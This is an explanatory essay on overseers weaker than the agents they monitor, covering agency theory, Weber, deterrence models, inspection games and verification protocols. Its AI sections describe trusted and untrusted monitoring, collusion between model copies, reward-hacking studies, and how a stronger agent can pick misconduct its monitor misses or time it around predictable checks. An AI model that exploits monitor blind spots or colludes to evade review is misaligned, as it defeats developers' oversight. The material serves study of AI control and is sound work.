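# Monitoring by overseers less capable than the agent they watch

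## In what ways can an overseer be less capable than the agent it watches?

Monitoring means watching how someone does work for somebody else, in the hope of keeping the work honest. The watcher often knows much less about the work than the person doing it. Patients cannot judge most of what a surgeon does, and government ministers oversee civil servants who have spent their whole careers in one department. AI companies now have a similar problem, because they use AI models to review the work of other models, and the reviewer is often the weaker of the two.

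### Principals, agents and overseers

In economics, an agency relationship is one in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, in some domain of decisions, as Stephen Ross described it in 1973. When a patient has a hip replaced, she is the principal and the surgeon is her agent. The overseer, or monitor, is whoever watches the agent. The patient could be the overseer, but she will be under anaesthetic during the operation, so it is more often someone acting for her, such as a hospital review board or a medical regulator.

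Kenneth Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called the relation between physician and patient "a notorious case". The patient goes to the physician because he knows things she doesn't, so she cannot check whether he is as diligent as he could be. Arrow divided principals' difficulties into two types, which he named hidden action and hidden information.

Hidden action is conduct that the principal can neither observe nor infer from the result. If a good operation always produced a good hip, the patient could infer the surgeon's care from her recovery. In Arrow's model, the outcome is a random variable whose distribution depends on what the agent does. More effort raises the chance that the outcome exceeds any given level, but doesn't guarantee a good one.

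An overseer who sees only one outcome learns little about how the work was done. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that careful surgery goes well 95% of the time and hurried surgery 90%, and that one surgeon in ten hurries. A patient whose operation goes badly should then raise her estimate that her surgeon hurried from 10% to about 18%, which is hardly grounds for an accusation. A review board that can look at 400 operations by the same surgeon should expect about 20 bad results from careful work and about 40 from hurried work. Chance alone seldom produces a gap that wide, so the board can judge much more reliably, assuming that the patients are otherwise similar, which in real hospitals they often aren't.

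With hidden information, by contrast, the principal may see the whole action and still be unable to judge it, because the agent is acting on something the principal has not observed. A surgeon opens the patient, finds damage that the scan missed, and removes more bone than he had planned. Even with a film of the operation, the patient could not tell whether the surgeon was right to do so. One of Arrow's examples was the planned economy, in which each factory's managers know how much it could produce and the central planner does not. The managers have a reason to understate that amount, since lower targets are easier to meet.

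Textbooks often call these two problems moral hazard and adverse selection, though Arrow thought these insurance terms fit only special cases. *Agency Theory*, a review of the field by Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), distinguishes the problems by timing. Hidden information concerns what kind of agent the principal is about to hire, and hidden action concerns what the agent does once hired. Arrow's definition of hidden information is wider and suits monitoring better, because an agent keeps learning things the overseer doesn't know long after being hired.

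### Access, understanding and power

Arrow's two types sort problems by what the agent keeps to himself. To identify what an overseer needs in order to respond, it is more useful to separate access (the record of what the agent did), understanding (the ability to interpret the record) and power (the means to act on it). A regulator investigating a death in surgery lacks access if the hospital kept no notes of the operation. A patient who receives the complete notes but cannot tell a routine complication from a blunder lacks understanding. A junior nurse who recognizes a blunder as it happens lacks power if nobody in the room has to listen.

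Each shortfall needs its own remedy, and the remedies are poor substitutes for one another. More paperwork doesn't help a patient who can't read what she already has, nor would further training help the nurse.

Agency theory deals more easily with a principal's lack of access to information than with its lack of understanding. As Zhang and Papagiannidis explain, the theory treats information as something a principal can pay to improve, through audits, IT systems, disclosure rules or third-party verification. But formal models usually assume, as Arrow's does, that principal and agent both decide optimally within their constraints, so a principal in such a model knows what to make of any information it obtains. Arrow was aware that real people are not like this, and he listed the costs of understanding a complicated contract and of verifying which of its terms apply among the things his theory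 left out.

The three overlap somewhat in practice. An overseer who doesn't understand the work won't know which records to ask for, so poor understanding tends to lead to poor access. Still, they occur separately often enough to be worth distinguishing, and an overseer who is much weaker than the agent in one respect may be strong in another.

Legal authority is the clearest example. Members of parliament are usually laymen in the subjects they investigate, but they can legally require experts to answer their questions. Under the rules in the Austrian Parliament's *Investigating Committees*, the people a committee questions must testify truthfully, and at the committee's request, a court can penalise an unjustified refusal. Police can bring in anyone who ignores a summons. Civil servants cannot plead official secrecy, although the committee may hear them behind closed doors.

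A less capable overseer may also have more time. A reviewer may spend a week on a decision that the surgeon made in ten seconds. The overseer can also use records that the agent can't alter, such as the anaesthetic machine's log of the patient's blood pressure during the operation. So "less capable" here means less capable at the agent's own work, and an overseer with that disadvantage can still have several advantages.

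### Weber on officials and their masters

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave one of the best-known early statements of the problem in his account of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, which his wife Marianne published in 1921/22, after his death (Sager and Rosser, 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*). Weber writes, in the chapter as it appears in the anthology *The Anthropology of the State*, that the political "master" always stands before the trained official "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this held for every kind of master, however much power they had, whether an absolute monarch, an elected president, a parliament that can vote out the government, or a people with the right to remove officials.

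Weber's example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose officials ignored his angry decrees to abolish serfdom, treating them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber argues that an absolute monarch is in one sense worse off than a constitutional king, because he hears about the administration only from the administration. A constitutional king also hears public criticism of it, so he can control the experts better despite having less formal power. According to Weber, officials understand this and add to their advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret.

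Weber (1918), *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland*, a political essay on parliament and government in Germany, sets out the distinction between access and understanding. He argued that officials owe their position to two kinds of knowledge. They have specialist training that outsiders lack, and they have *Dienstwissen*, or official information, the concrete facts of a case that reach an official only through the apparatus he works in. In the English translation, Weber, in *Political Writings*, prescribes a separate remedy for each. For specialist knowledge, he wanted experts to conduct cross-examinations under oath before a parliamentary committee that could summon the officials of the department concerned. For official information, he wanted access to files, inspections on the spot and, in extreme cases, sworn testimony from the people involved. The Reichstag, the German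 parliament of the time, had the right to none of this, and he concluded that its members were condemned to ignorance as well as amateurism.

The Reichstag needed a right of enquiry, which is a form of power. Weber thought parliament would rarely have to use this right, because its mere existence would make senior officials account for themselves. He credited the integrity of English officials partly to this effect.

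Weber offers examples but no measurements, and the 1918 essay is a wartime polemic in favour of a stronger parliament. He also qualifies the claim. In the chapter on bureaucracy, he leaves open whether the power of officials is growing, and notes that a monarch with plenty of ambitious applicants can easily replace an inconvenient official. He also describes officials as outmatched when they try to regulate private business, because firms know their own field better (a mistake costs them money) and hide their secrets more safely. The passages therefore support the claim that officials know more than those who oversee them, but leave open whether officials get their way.

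Weber thought it right that a minister should know less than his permanent undersecretary, because modern administration requires specialist training, while deciding what it is for does not. On this view, a less expert overseer is a normal part of political control, and the task is to give him the means to do his job.

Weber also described how rulers coped by gathering specialists into councils that argued matters out in front of them, using experts to check one another. This was slow and cumbersome, and rulers dropped it when they wanted quick and unambiguous decisions.

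### Four things that monitoring can achieve

An overseer can have several different aims in monitoring an agent. One is deterrence, where the agent behaves because it expects consequences if it doesn't. Weber's right of enquiry works this way. Another is catching misconduct in time to stop it, as when a second surgeon halts an operation on the wrong knee. A third is learning which agents to trust. Zhang and Papagiannidis list trial assignments, probation and audited track records among the ways principals do this. Finally, monitoring can leave a record that lets somebody correct the damage later, even if nobody understood what was happening at the time.

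An overseer's ability to deter misconduct is separate from its ability to catch it. An empty speed-camera housing deters drivers who believe it works but catches nobody, while a well-hidden camera catches plenty of drivers but deters none until word gets round. AI companies routinely look for misconduct in records of what their agents have already done. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how developers check the agents that do their internal work. Other AI models read transcripts of the agents' actions and flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers then examine the flags. Because this review happens after the agent has acted, it cannot stop the action under review. It may stop the next one, depending on how long detection takes, and GovAI wants companies to publish that delay.

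The four aims also make different demands on the overseer. Stopping misconduct in progress is the hardest, since the overseer needs access, understanding and power all at once and at the speed of the work. A useful record requires only access at the time, provided that someone more capable reads it eventually. That makes escalation, the passing of a suspicion to a party with more expertise or more power, a natural move for a weak overseer. Learning whom to trust can wait for understanding too, and Weber observed that laymen can judge an expert's qualifications only by experience, after he has served. Deterrence depends on what the agent believes about the overseer, which may be more or less than the truth. (How much deterrence an unreliable monitor can produce is a question of probabilities and penalties.)

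The aims also conflict somewhat, because when a monitor deters misconduct well, its owner learns little about how the agent would behave unwatched. If a monitor reports no misconduct for a year, the agent may be honest, the monitor may have deterred it from cheating, or it may have cheated throughout without being caught. The reports are the same in all three cases, but the cases call for very different decisions about whether to keep monitoring the agent and whether to give it more to do.

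### Trusted monitoring in AI

In AI, the problem currently takes the form of trusted monitoring, in which a developer uses a model it believes to be safe, usually a weaker one, to review the work of a stronger model it trusts less. The monitor scores each piece of work for how suspicious it looks, and a human audits the work that scores high.

The survey *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) places this within scalable oversight, the wider search for methods by which less capable systems can supervise more capable ones. Unlike a patient, a developer can in principle log everything its agent does and switch the agent off. In practice, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, a 2026 opinion piece from Tech Policy Press, argues that the infrastructure to observe agents, detect their failures and intervene is not yet mature enough for the number of agents now at work.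 Outsiders can see even less. According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have published too little for anyone else to judge how well their monitoring works overall.

When a developer has the full record, the monitor's likely weakness is that it can't understand what it reads. A stronger monitor would help, but the developer may have less reason to trust it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* describes a compromise, called untrusted monitoring, for cases in which the trusted model can't follow the untrusted model's reasoning. An isolated copy of the untrusted model acts as the reviewer, and the developer withholds details of the problem from it so that the two copies can't collude. OpenAI seems to favor stronger monitors. In the discussion under *How we monitor internal coding agents*, someone replying for the monitoring team says it makes sense for now to rely mainly on the company's most powerful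 models as monitors, with older models also reading the same transcripts. They accept that collusion is a concern and that the company needs to measure it.

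## How much misconduct can an unreliable monitor deter?

A monitor that misses most misconduct can still deter it, because it only has to make the agent expect a worse outcome from misconduct than from honesty. Whether it can do that depends on how often it checks, how well it distinguishes misconduct from good conduct, and how much the agent loses when flagged.

### When a noisy signal is worth having

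*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows that a principal who already pays an agent by results gains from imperfect information about the agent's action whenever that information reveals something about it that the outcome doesn't.

In Holmström's example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Some breakdowns start in a component he can't control. If the owner can find out which component failed, she should pay him more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control. Similarly, a nurse's report that a surgeon skipped a safety check is worth using even if she is often wrong, as long as she makes such reports more often when he did skip it. A second scan of a hip that has plainly failed adds no information about whether he skipped the check, and neither does a coin toss.

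To put this formally, let a be the agent's action, x the outcome and y the extra signal. Without the signal, the agent's pay can depend only on x. With it, pay can depend on both x and y. The signal is uninformative if the joint probability of x and y, given a, splits into two factors:

P(x, y | a) = g(x, y) · k(x, a)

Only the second factor depends on the action, and y doesn't appear in it. So once the principal knows x, learning y can't change her estimate of a. Statisticians then call x a sufficient statistic. Holmström proved that if the probability splits in this way, no contract that uses y improves on the best contract that ignores it. If it doesn't split, some contract that uses y leaves both principal and agent strictly better off. The proof requires that the agent has a single best action under the old contract, and that this action isn't at the limit of what the agent can do.

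The result covers even very noisy signals. The agent in the model dislikes risk, and tying his pay to an unreliable report adds risk, so the proof makes pay depend on the signal only slightly. As this dependence is reduced, the harm from the added risk shrinks faster than the benefit from better incentives, so a small enough dependence is always worthwhile. Even what Holmström calls "the most casual supervision" therefore has some value if it is free. Under mild conditions, a simple contract based on a report with only two values, such as flag or no flag, is enough to produce a gain.

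The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain, which Holmström notes may be negligible. The model also assumes that principal and agent agree on how the agent's action affects the probabilities. This is a demanding assumption for an overseer who doesn't understand the work. A patient who learns that her blood pressure dropped during surgery can't use this fact unless she knows whether careless surgery makes such drops more common.

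### The deterrence condition

Deterrence is easier to analyze in a cruder model, where the monitor either flags the agent or doesn't. Suppose the agent can gain G from misconduct, and the monitor inspects a fraction p of the agent's actions. The monitor flags inspected misconduct with probability h, the hit rate, and inspected proper conduct with probability f, the false-alarm rate. The agent incurs a penalty F for each flag.

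An agent that misbehaves gains G and expects to lose phF. An agent that behaves properly gains nothing and still expects to lose pfF, because of false alarms. Misconduct doesn't pay if G − phF is no more than −pfF, which rearranges to:

p(h − f)F ≥ G

Deterrence depends on how much a monitor's hit rate exceeds its false-alarm rate. False alarms weaken deterrence because they penalise honest agents too, which leaves an agent less to lose by cheating. A monitor that flags everything has a perfect hit rate but no deterrent effect, because it penalises agents whether or not they cheat.

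Suppose the gain from cheating is 10, the penalty is 100, the hit rate is 0.3 and the false-alarm rate is 0.1. If the monitor inspects with probability p, cheating raises the expected penalty by p × (0.3 − 0.1) × 100, or 20p, which equals the gain when p is one half. At that rate, an agent that cheats gains 10 and expects to lose 15, while an honest one expects to lose 5, so both end up at −5. The monitor then misses 70% of the misconduct it inspects and 85% of all misconduct, but inspecting any more often makes cheating worse for the agent than honesty. Without false alarms, the break-even inspection rate would be one third.

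There are limits to what more inspection can achieve. Since p can't exceed 1, no inspection rate deters the agent if h − f is below G/F, which is 0.1 in this example. A monitor with a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25 could inspect everything and still impose an expected extra loss of only 5 on a cheat who gains 10. Doubling the penalty to 200 would rescue it, but only just, and only if it inspected everything. If h equals f, no penalty helps, because the agent faces the same risk of a flag whatever it does. This is Holmström's uninformative signal. (If h is lower than f, penalising flags actually encourages misconduct, and an overseer who knew this could do better by penalising the absence of a flag.)

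Many monitors produce a score, and the overseer chooses how high it must be to count as a flag. Suppose that lowering the threshold raises the hit rate from 0.3 to 0.5 and the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.25. The difference between the two rates grows from 0.2 to 0.25, so the overseer can deter misconduct by inspecting 40% of the time instead of 50%. But an honest agent's expected loss doubles from 5 to 10. If honest agents can work elsewhere, the principal will probably have to compensate them for this loss.

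Escalation is a better way to improve the numbers. If a human expert audits every flag, upholding 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the false ones, the hit rate for the whole process falls slightly, to 0.27, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01. Inspecting 39% of the time is then enough to deter misconduct, and an honest agent's expected loss drops from 5 to about 0.4. A weak monitor can therefore deter more misconduct than its own error rates suggest if a competent auditor checks its flags.

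With real monitors, deterrence depends on the hit rate that the agent expects for the misconduct it is considering, not the average over all misconduct. An agent that knows the work better than its monitor can choose the rewarding form of misconduct that the monitor is worst at spotting. Suppose the monitor's hit rate is 0.3 on average but 0.12 for one subtle kind of cheating that benefits the agent just as much. Then h − f for that kind is 0.02, and a penalty of 100 does not deter it even if the monitor inspects everything.

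### Punishing more instead of catching more

The condition contains the product of p and F, so a principal can inspect less if it punishes more. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, developed this idea into a theory of law enforcement. In Becker's model, a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. Risk-neutral offenders care only about the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Catching and convicting people takes police, judges and juries, whereas raising a fine costs almost nothing. The cheapest policy is then to lower the probability of conviction towards zero and raise the penalty to match.

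The table applies this substitution to the monitor from the worked example, with its hit rate of 0.3 and false-alarm rate of 0.1.

| Penalty | Inspection rate needed | Share of misconduct that draws a penalty | Honest actions that draw a penalty, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 15% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 1.5% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.15% | 5 |

An honest agent's expected loss is 5 in every row. In the last row, though, a few unlucky honest agents lose 10,000 each and the rest lose nothing. A risk-averse agent would much prefer the first row.

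Becker didn't think that real societies should combine a very low probability of punishment with a very high penalty. People with judicial experience commonly believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his theory, this is true only of offenders who like risk, and for them the best policy combines a moderate probability with a moderate penalty. He cites two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States which found that the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. He also points out that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high. Raising the penalty then makes a flag less likely to lead to any penalty, which can cancel the gain in deterrence.

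Jeremy Bentham had argued that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". Becker replied that this holds if the authorities can't control the probability of punishment. When they can choose both the probability and the penalty, the two often rise together, as they do for more serious crimes. An overseer that doesn't understand the work is closer to Bentham's case. It can check more often, but the difference between its hit rate and false-alarm rate depends on its ability, so raising the penalty may be the main option left.

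But penalties usually have a ceiling. An employer can dismiss someone only once, and a bankrupt firm can't pay a larger fine. With a gain of 10 and a difference of 0.2 between the two rates, the monitor has to inspect everything to deter the agent if the maximum penalty is 50. If the maximum is 40, the monitor can't deter the agent at all.

A penalty can also change how an agent sees its choice. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* describes a study by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) in which daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, because they saw the fine as the price of permission. The fine seems to have raised G by removing the parents' reluctance to be late.

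F in the condition is the loss as the agent values it, so a penalty the agent doesn't care about counts as zero. This may be true of penalties for AI models, which have no salary or licence to lose. A threat to retrain a model or shut it down deters it only if its training has made it act as though the threat matters. According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), earlier work had not systematically tested Becker's theory on language models.

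The evidence from 2026 is mixed. When people play a game in which each can contribute tokens to a group, letting them punish one another raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the same option lowered contributions among language models by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Punishment by other players differs from a developer's sanction, but the result is a reason to doubt that penalties which work on people will also work on language models.

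*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) applies criminology to reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score on its task. A cue intended to discourage cheating cut Kimi K3's cheating rate from 95% to 43%. It had no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen, even though, earlier in the study, they had cited deterrence most often as their reason for refusing to cheat. The paper suggests that developers may need to build safeguards into an agent's environment instead of stating them in its instructions.

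In *Law in Silico* (2025), a language model playing the citizens of several simulated countries produced fewer crimes as the perceived punishment grew. This suggests that the model has learned how people respond to punishment, but it doesn't show that the model responds the same way when its own conduct is at stake.

If F really is zero, an overseer can still reduce the agent's gain by blocking or reversing what it does. That may limit the damage, but an agent that loses nothing when it fails has no reason not to try. (Monitors without sanctions can still be useful in other ways.)

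### Rare misconduct and repeated checks

A monitor good enough to deter misconduct may still be a poor basis for accusing anyone. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them bad, and a monitor with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 inspects them all. It should flag about 7 bad actions and about 500 good ones. Only about one alarm in 72 is correct, even though this monitor is much better than the one in the earlier example.

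With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100, this monitor would deter misconduct by inspecting only 16% of actions, provided that every flag led to a penalty. Few principals would accept that, because nearly everyone they punished would be innocent. If they insist on a reliable audit before any penalty, deterrence depends on how many alarms the auditors can handle. When the audit never errs, only misconduct is penalized, so the chance of a penalty for misconduct has to reach 10% to deter it. The monitor flags 70% of misconduct, so the auditors have to examine about one alarm in seven, or roughly 73 of the 507. If they have time for only 50, the threat of a penalty is too weak to deter misconduct.

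A weak monitor can have a good chance of catching misconduct that takes many steps. Suppose the misconduct takes 20 steps and the monitor has a 10% chance of noticing it at each one. If the chances are independent, the monitor has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of missing all 20, so it catches the agent about 88% of the time. An agent that can do the same damage in one step has a 10% chance of being caught.

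The calculation fails if the monitor has the same blind spot at every step. A monitor that always recognises one scheme in ten and never recognises the other nine also has an average hit rate of 10% per step, but after 20 steps it has still caught only 10% of the schemes. The monitor that catches 88% has the same average rate per step, so that rate alone can't be used to tell the two apart. Looking again helps when an overseer missed something through inattention, but if it didn't understand what it saw, it will mostly repeat the error, and a different kind of monitor would be more useful.

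False alarms accumulate in the same way. If errors are independent, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per step flags about 64% of honest 20-step jobs at least once. At 1% per step, it flags about 18%. So a monitor that watches long tasks needs a very low false-alarm rate at each step.

### The inspection game

So far, the overseer has been free to choose the inspection rate. In practice, inspecting takes resources, and an overseer may stop when it no longer seems worthwhile. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector decides whether to inspect and an inspectee decides whether to break the rules. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to the analysis of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. It treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the data come from someone who may be trying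 to mislead the tester.

In the earlier example, the monitor has a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and the agent faces a penalty of 100 for a gain of 10. If each inspection lowers the overseer's payoff by 3 and flagging misconduct raises it by 100, then inspecting an agent that cheats with probability q brings an average benefit of 30q. The inspection is therefore worthwhile only if q is above 10%.

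If the overseer always inspects, the agent stops cheating. The overseer then has no reason to spend resources on inspections, but if it stops inspecting, the agent cheats every time. The only stable outcome is for both to randomise. The overseer inspects half the time, which leaves the agent indifferent between cheating and honesty. The agent cheats 10% of the time, which leaves the overseer indifferent about inspecting.

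Oddly, each side's behaviour in this equilibrium depends on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the penalty leaves cheating at 10%, because the overseer responds by halving the inspection rate to 25%. Halving the cost of an inspection cuts cheating to 5%. Raising the hit rate to 0.6 cuts inspections to 20% and cheating to 5%.

False alarms make the overseer more reluctant to look. If each false alarm reduces the overseer's payoff by 10, perhaps through wasted audits, the agent cheats about 13% of the time instead of 10%. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms, although some models of inspection treat every loss to one side as a gain to the other.

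The overseer can do better if it commits to an inspection rate in advance and the agent believes it. Inspecting 51% of the time makes cheating unprofitable, so a self-interested agent that would otherwise have cheated 10% of the time stops altogether. This requires hardly any extra inspections. However, the overseer must keep paying for inspections that find nothing except false alarms, and someone will eventually propose cutting the budget. A legal duty to inspect can remove that temptation, as can software that selects cases at random, if nobody can easily switch it off.

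Inspections have to be unpredictable as well as frequent, since an agent that knows the timetable can misbehave between visits. Von Stengel analysed a version with several stages, in which someone might, for example, steal nuclear material a little at a time. The inspector doesn't know what happened in periods without an inspection, but under reasonable assumptions about the payoffs this does no harm, because the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded. By committing to that strategy, the inspector can induce legal behaviour as long as some inspections remain.

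### Who should monitor whom

When a principal can't judge an agent's work, someone who does similar work may be able to. But that person also needs a reason to work hard, or their reports will be worthless. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) studies how a principal should arrange such monitoring. One of its examples is software engineering, where engineers review code related to their own.

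They represent tasks as points on a line from 0 to 1. Each point has an unknown state, either A or B, and an agent's job is to find the state at her own point. The principal knows the state at point 0, his own area of expertise, and nothing else directly. Nearby points are more likely to share a state. For two points at distance d, the probability that they do is:

½ + ½e^(−λd)

Here λ measures how quickly tasks become unrelated with distance d. The states always agree at distance zero. As λd grows, the probability of agreement falls towards one half, where knowing one state doesn't help predict the other.

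An agent who works bears an effort cost c and reports the true state at her point. If she shirks, her report is arbitrary. The principal sees only the reports and his own state, and he can't impose fines, so he motivates agents by paying a bonus when their reports match. The agents don't care about risk. Ichihashi and colleagues also require the contract to be robust, meaning every agent should want to work without relying on the others to work.

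A shirking agent matches her monitor's report half the time, while a working agent matches it with the probability given above. Working therefore raises her chance of the bonus by ½e^(−λd), so the bonus must be at least 2ce^(λd) to make up for the effort. This is the deterrence condition again, with the effort saved as the gain from misconduct, the lost bonus as the penalty, and a mismatch as the flag. The flag's hit rate is one half, and its false-alarm rate rises towards one half as the tasks grow further apart.

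The cheapest robust arrangement is a chain in which the principal monitors the agent whose task is closest to his own expertise, that agent monitors the one whose task is next closest, and so on. The required bonus grows exponentially with the distance between a monitor's expertise and the task being monitored, so a chain costs less than having the principal monitor distant tasks directly.

Suppose λ is 2, effort costs 1, and two agents work at 0.5 and 1 (all invented values). If the principal monitors both directly, his expected payments total about 12.1. With the chain, they total about 7.4. If he first monitors the distant agent and then uses her report and his own knowledge to check the nearer one, they total about 10.9. The order matters because no one can rely on a monitor's reports until her own incentives are secure.

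Letting the two agents monitor each other would be cheaper still, at about 6.3, because the nearer agent's pay could then also depend on the distant agent's report. But it has a second equilibrium in which both shirk. If the first agent's report is a guess, the second can't improve her chance of matching it by working, and if the second shirks, the first agent's bonus is too small to be worth the effort. Ichihashi and colleagues rule this out by using the chain, which costs more and ignores some informative reports. Holmström's theorem would support using those reports, but it applies to a single agent and a signal that arrives regardless of what anyone else does.

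In the model, all agents can do their own tasks equally well and differ only in distance, meaning how closely their work relates to the principal's. The result therefore supports passing oversight through people with overlapping knowledge, but it doesn't establish that a chain works when each agent is more capable than the one above. The model also assumes that errors depend only on distance, so it leaves out blind spots that everyone in the chain shares.

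When monitoring is costly, work that the principal finds hard to oversee gets less attention than it deserves. The principal learns most if the agents spread out, but motivating them costs him less if they stay close to each other and to him. In one calculation with four agents, the best spacing falls from about 0.22 to 0.16 once he takes incentives into account, so the furthest agent works at about 0.63 instead of 0.89.

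The principal can largely avoid this loss by keeping assignments secret. He usually gives the agents different tasks, but occasionally gives two of them the same one and promises a large bonus if their reports match. An agent can't rule out that someone else is doing the same work, so she has a reason to do it properly. As the overlaps become rarer and the bonuses larger, the expected payments approach the lowest possible level, twice the effort cost per agent. Like Becker's substitution, this scheme combines rare checks with high stakes, and it has similar limits. The principal may not be able to afford the bonuses, and risk-averse agents will value a tiny chance of one at less than its expected value.

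Ichihashi and colleagues assume that agents don't collude. They suggest that if agents can talk but can't pay each other, the principal might deter collusion by penalising reviews that agree too closely with what the reviewed agent knows. Bribes are a more serious problem, and preventing them might require paying the agents higher in the chain so much that those below can't afford to bribe them.

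## When is checking work easier than doing it?

An overseer who misses most misconduct has to make up for it with frequent inspections or heavy penalties. But for some kinds of work, even a weak overseer can be almost certain whether a result is right, because checking it takes far less skill and effort than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. When the product is hundreds of digits long, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but finding the factors becomes so hard that RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do it.

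Verification means checking a claimed result without redoing the work that produced it. For example, if a worker claims to have factored a large number, the checker can multiply the factors together and compare the result with the original number. The checker doesn't have to trust the worker or know how he found the factors. Most results don't come with evidence that is this easy to check, but computer scientists have found ways to verify some of them anyway.

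### A random test for a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices, each with n rows and n columns, by the schoolbook method, a computer combines every row of the first with every column of the second, which takes n³ multiplications. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product that is much quicker than multiplying the matrices again.

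Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A worker reports that their product is a matrix C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 50. To test C, the checker flips a coin for each entry of a short list of 0s and 1s, the vector r. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two always match. With matrices this small, there are only four vectors she could pick:

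| r | B times r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

For matrices of any size, at least half of the vectors of 0s and 1s expose a wrong product. If an entry of C is wrong, the vectors form pairs that differ only in the position matching that entry's column. Switching that position from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in the entry's row by the size of the error, so the mismatch can't be zero for both vectors in a pair.

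A wrong product passes k independent trials with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 trials. Each trial on n × n matrices takes about 3n² multiplications, so 20 trials on matrices with 1,000 rows take about 60 million, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion. Faster ways to multiply matrices exist, but no known method takes as few as order n² operations.

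A single trial has a hit rate of at least 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of zero. With the earlier gain of 10 and penalty of 100, testing 20% of the worker's products once each is enough to deter cheating. If each tested product gets 20 trials, testing just over 10% is enough.

Freivalds' test also avoids two weaknesses of ordinary monitors. Its hit rate holds for every possible wrong product, so a worker can't improve his odds by choosing a particular kind of error. Each trial also uses new coin flips, so an error that one trial misses is no more likely to be missed by the next. Both advantages disappear if the worker can predict the vectors. If he knows that the checker will use (1, 0), for example, he can put anything in the second column and the test won't detect it.

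### Questioning a stronger prover

Freivalds' checker never has to question the worker, but a checker who can ask questions can verify much more. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who has unlimited power but may lie. An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince her of a false one, except with a small probability.

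Graph isomorphism is a well-known example. A graph is a network of points joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. Showing that they aren't seems harder, because even 20 points allow more than two quintillion relabellings, and no known method is guaranteed to be fast for all large graphs.

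The verifier can still check the claim that the two graphs are not isomorphic. She secretly picks one of them at random, scrambles its labels, shows the prover the result and asks which graph she started from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, a scrambled copy of one looks exactly like a scrambled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess, with a 50% chance of being wrong. If she repeats the test 20 times, picking and scrambling afresh each time, a guessing prover has about a one in a million chance of getting every answer right. The verifier can mark the answers without solving the problem herself because she knows which graph she picked.

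The proof fails if the prover can see her coin. In 1986, Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any problem with an interactive proof of this kind also has one in which the verifier lets the prover see her coin flips. Even then, the prover must commit to the answers that a flip will test before he learns its result. Without randomness, questioning adds nothing, because the prover could work out all the questions in advance and hand over his answers as a single written proof.

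In 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised a more general technique, the sum-check protocol. It lets a verifier check the sum of a formula over every combination of 0s and 1s without adding up all the terms. For example, the formula g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1 has the values 1, 1, 3 and 6 at the four combinations, so the sum is 11. Suppose the prover claims it is 12.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 7x + 2, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 11. To get 12, the prover has to send a different one, such as 8x + 2.
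2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 42, when the truth is 37. He now has to defend a false claim about a smaller sum.
3. She asks for g(5, y) as a formula in y. The truth is 15y + 11, but to match 42 he has to send something else, such as 20y + 11.
4. She picks a random y, say 7. His formula gives 151. She calculates g(5, 7) herself, gets 116, and catches him.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover escapes detection only if the verifier picks the point where they cross. The verifier makes this very unlikely by choosing from a large range of numbers. The full protocol uses arithmetic modulo a large prime and allows curves as well as lines. For a formula with 50 variables, the verifier needs only 50 rounds to check a sum of about a quadrillion terms.

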